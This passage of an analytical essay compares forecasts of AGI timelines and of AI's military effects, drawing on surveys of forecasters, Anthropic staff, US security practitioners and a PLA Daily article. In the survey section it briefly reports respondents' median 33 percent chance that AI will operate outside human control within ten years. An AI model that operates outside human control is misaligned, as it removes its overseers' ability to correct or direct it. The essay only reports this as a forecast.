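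Definitions can't explain all of this, because Epoch AI's forecasters were dating a more demanding achievement than the institute's experts were, yet half of them expected it two decades earlier. A contest about AI progress probably attracts people who already expect a lot of it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their practitioners' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but one of the two forecasts they cite is for "weakly general" AI, which is much easier to achieve. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, whose own panel is far more cautious.

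The heads of AI companies give some of the earliest dates for AGI. According to Small Wars Journal, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects it in 2029 or 2030, while Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have said it may come in 2026 or early 2027. They know their own systems well, but they also need to impress investors.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

The arguments for a decisive advantage depend more on AI that can make discoveries than on AI that can do office work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that 91 percent of responding staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults.

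Anthropic's staff may know more than the public, since some of them work with models that nobody outside can use. But they also chose to join an AI company and gain if others share their optimism. The survey can't separate these explanations for the disagreement. It does show that both groups had similar views of what AI can do now, and that in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment. But their experience with AI differed, with 59 percent of Anthropic's staff saying that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of adults who use AI at work.

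Something similar may divide people who argue about AI in war. An officer who saw a classifier fail in the snow and an engineer who saw an agent repair a program overnight could share a theory of war and still expect very different things from the next model.

Sacher and colleagues' economic model gives a median forecast of 17.1 percent growth in American output in 2030 based on the staff's answers, and 5.4 percent based on the public's. At those rates, output would double in about four and a half years and 13 years, respectively. Both rates are extraordinary for a rich country. But even the staff's figure is far below the yearly doubling that Binder thinks robot factories could achieve, so people who expect great discoveries by 2030 don't necessarily expect an industrial explosion by then.

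### What security officials expect in war

Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners directly about AI's military effects. Of the respondents, 87 percent had served in the US government. The military risk they ranked highest was that AI would accelerate decisions beyond human command. They saw the largest military opportunities in cyber defense and decision support, although they expected AI to favor cyber attackers first. Fifty-four percent thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

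When asked what holds military AI back, they blamed people and institutions rather than the technology itself. They pointed especially to workers' understanding of AI, the way data is organized and the speed of procurement. This agrees with the skeptics' organizational premises, although most of the respondents expect AGI-like systems within about six years. But they may have been thinking of current tools. An AGI could reorganize the data and explain itself to an untrained worker, but it couldn't sign a procurement contract unless somebody gave it the authority.

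The survey provides little evidence about whether AGI would transform war. The retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, write in the foreword that every finding rests on the assumption that AI could be extraordinarily powerful. More than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the sample also leans toward people with an interest in the subject. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project.

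Respondents also disagreed about the largest risk. The median respondent gave a 33 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. With a spread that wide, the median is a poor guide to what any particular adviser would tell a president.

### A Chinese general on AGI

An article in the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, provides some evidence of what a potential enemy's officers expect, which American surveys can't show. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University published the article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, on January 21, 2025. Hu has held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large computer wargaming system.

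Rong and Hu describe a view much like Daniels's but reject it for AGI, so at least one senior Chinese military thinker, Hu, knows the skeptics' case. Many people, they write, think large models only improve existing weapons and will not bring a true military revolution, and they compare this with cyberwarfare, whose early promise now looks exaggerated. Rong and Hu argue that "AGI's disruptive nature is entirely different", mainly because it would speed up science and technology. They expect autonomous weapons that are strong in attack and hard to defend against. They don't fully accept the skeptics' view for present AI either, writing that current military uses, from autonomous weapons to logistics, are hard to describe as mere improvements to existing equipment.

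Rong and Hu are less confident about what AGI would do to deterrence. If a state doesn't let AGI fire its weapons, they argue, its threats are much weaker, but if it does, machines decide who lives and dies. Better predictions could prevent some wars that begin in miscalculation, but they could also make leaders overconfident. If AGI gave attackers an advantage, striking first would look like the best defense. Lack of experience with AGI also makes it easy to overestimate an opponent's, they add. They still want people to keep control, and they say AGI is fundamentally unable to grasp the practical side of the science of war, though they give little argument for this.

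The newspaper's editors check articles against the official line, so the article's appearance shows that the military tolerated this view in public, but that doesn't make two authors' views state policy. Chinese military writing since then has dealt mostly with practical matters, such as procurement and how to use the DeepSeek models. A national plan from August 2025 sets targets for spreading AI through the economy but none for reaching AGI. RAND invented the $200 billion program in its scenario, and most Western specialists doubt that Beijing is running anything like it. A player who took that scenario as a description of China would make the mistake Rong and Hu warn about.

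### How earlier forecasts turned out

Panels have tended to underestimate AI's test scores. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked predictions of how well models would do on three benchmarks by that June, including one of competition mathematics. Domain experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent, and superforecasters had given them lower probabilities still. The institute also found that AI had crossed a threshold relevant to biological risk in early 2025, although most of its biosecurity experts had not expected that until 2030.

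The 2026 forecasts may prove too low as well. The panel predicted the longest software task that any model would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the forecast with more than seven months of the year left. The median expert also expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected them by 2028. If METR's 80 percent horizon doubles every 129 days, as Metavert estimates for the 50 percent horizon, it would rise from three hours to eight in about six months.

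The panelists rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. In nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Panelists who expect to raise their ratings again should do so now.

These errors concern test scores, so they don't justify moving every date earlier. People often overestimate how quickly technology will be put to use. The Pentagon expected thousands of autonomous systems from Replicator and had hundreds by the deadline. A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress on a mathematics test could still overestimate how soon an army will reorganize around AI.

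Governments will act on such expectations anyway, and many officials can't easily check them. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes a respondent who called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality." Other respondents said policymakers depend on industry for expertise. If an AI company announced that it had achieved AGI, as in RAND's game, a president might have to ask that company or its competitors whether the claim was true.

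Some decisions have to be made before forecasters agree on when AGI will arrive. Suppose a navy now orders a missile submarine that will enter service in 2036 and retire in 2066. Even on the Forecasting Research Institute's late dates and strict definition, there is about a 60 percent chance that AGI will arrive before the submarine retires. Its designers therefore have a reason to plan for much better methods of finding submarines, though the forecast doesn't cover whether AGI will invent any.
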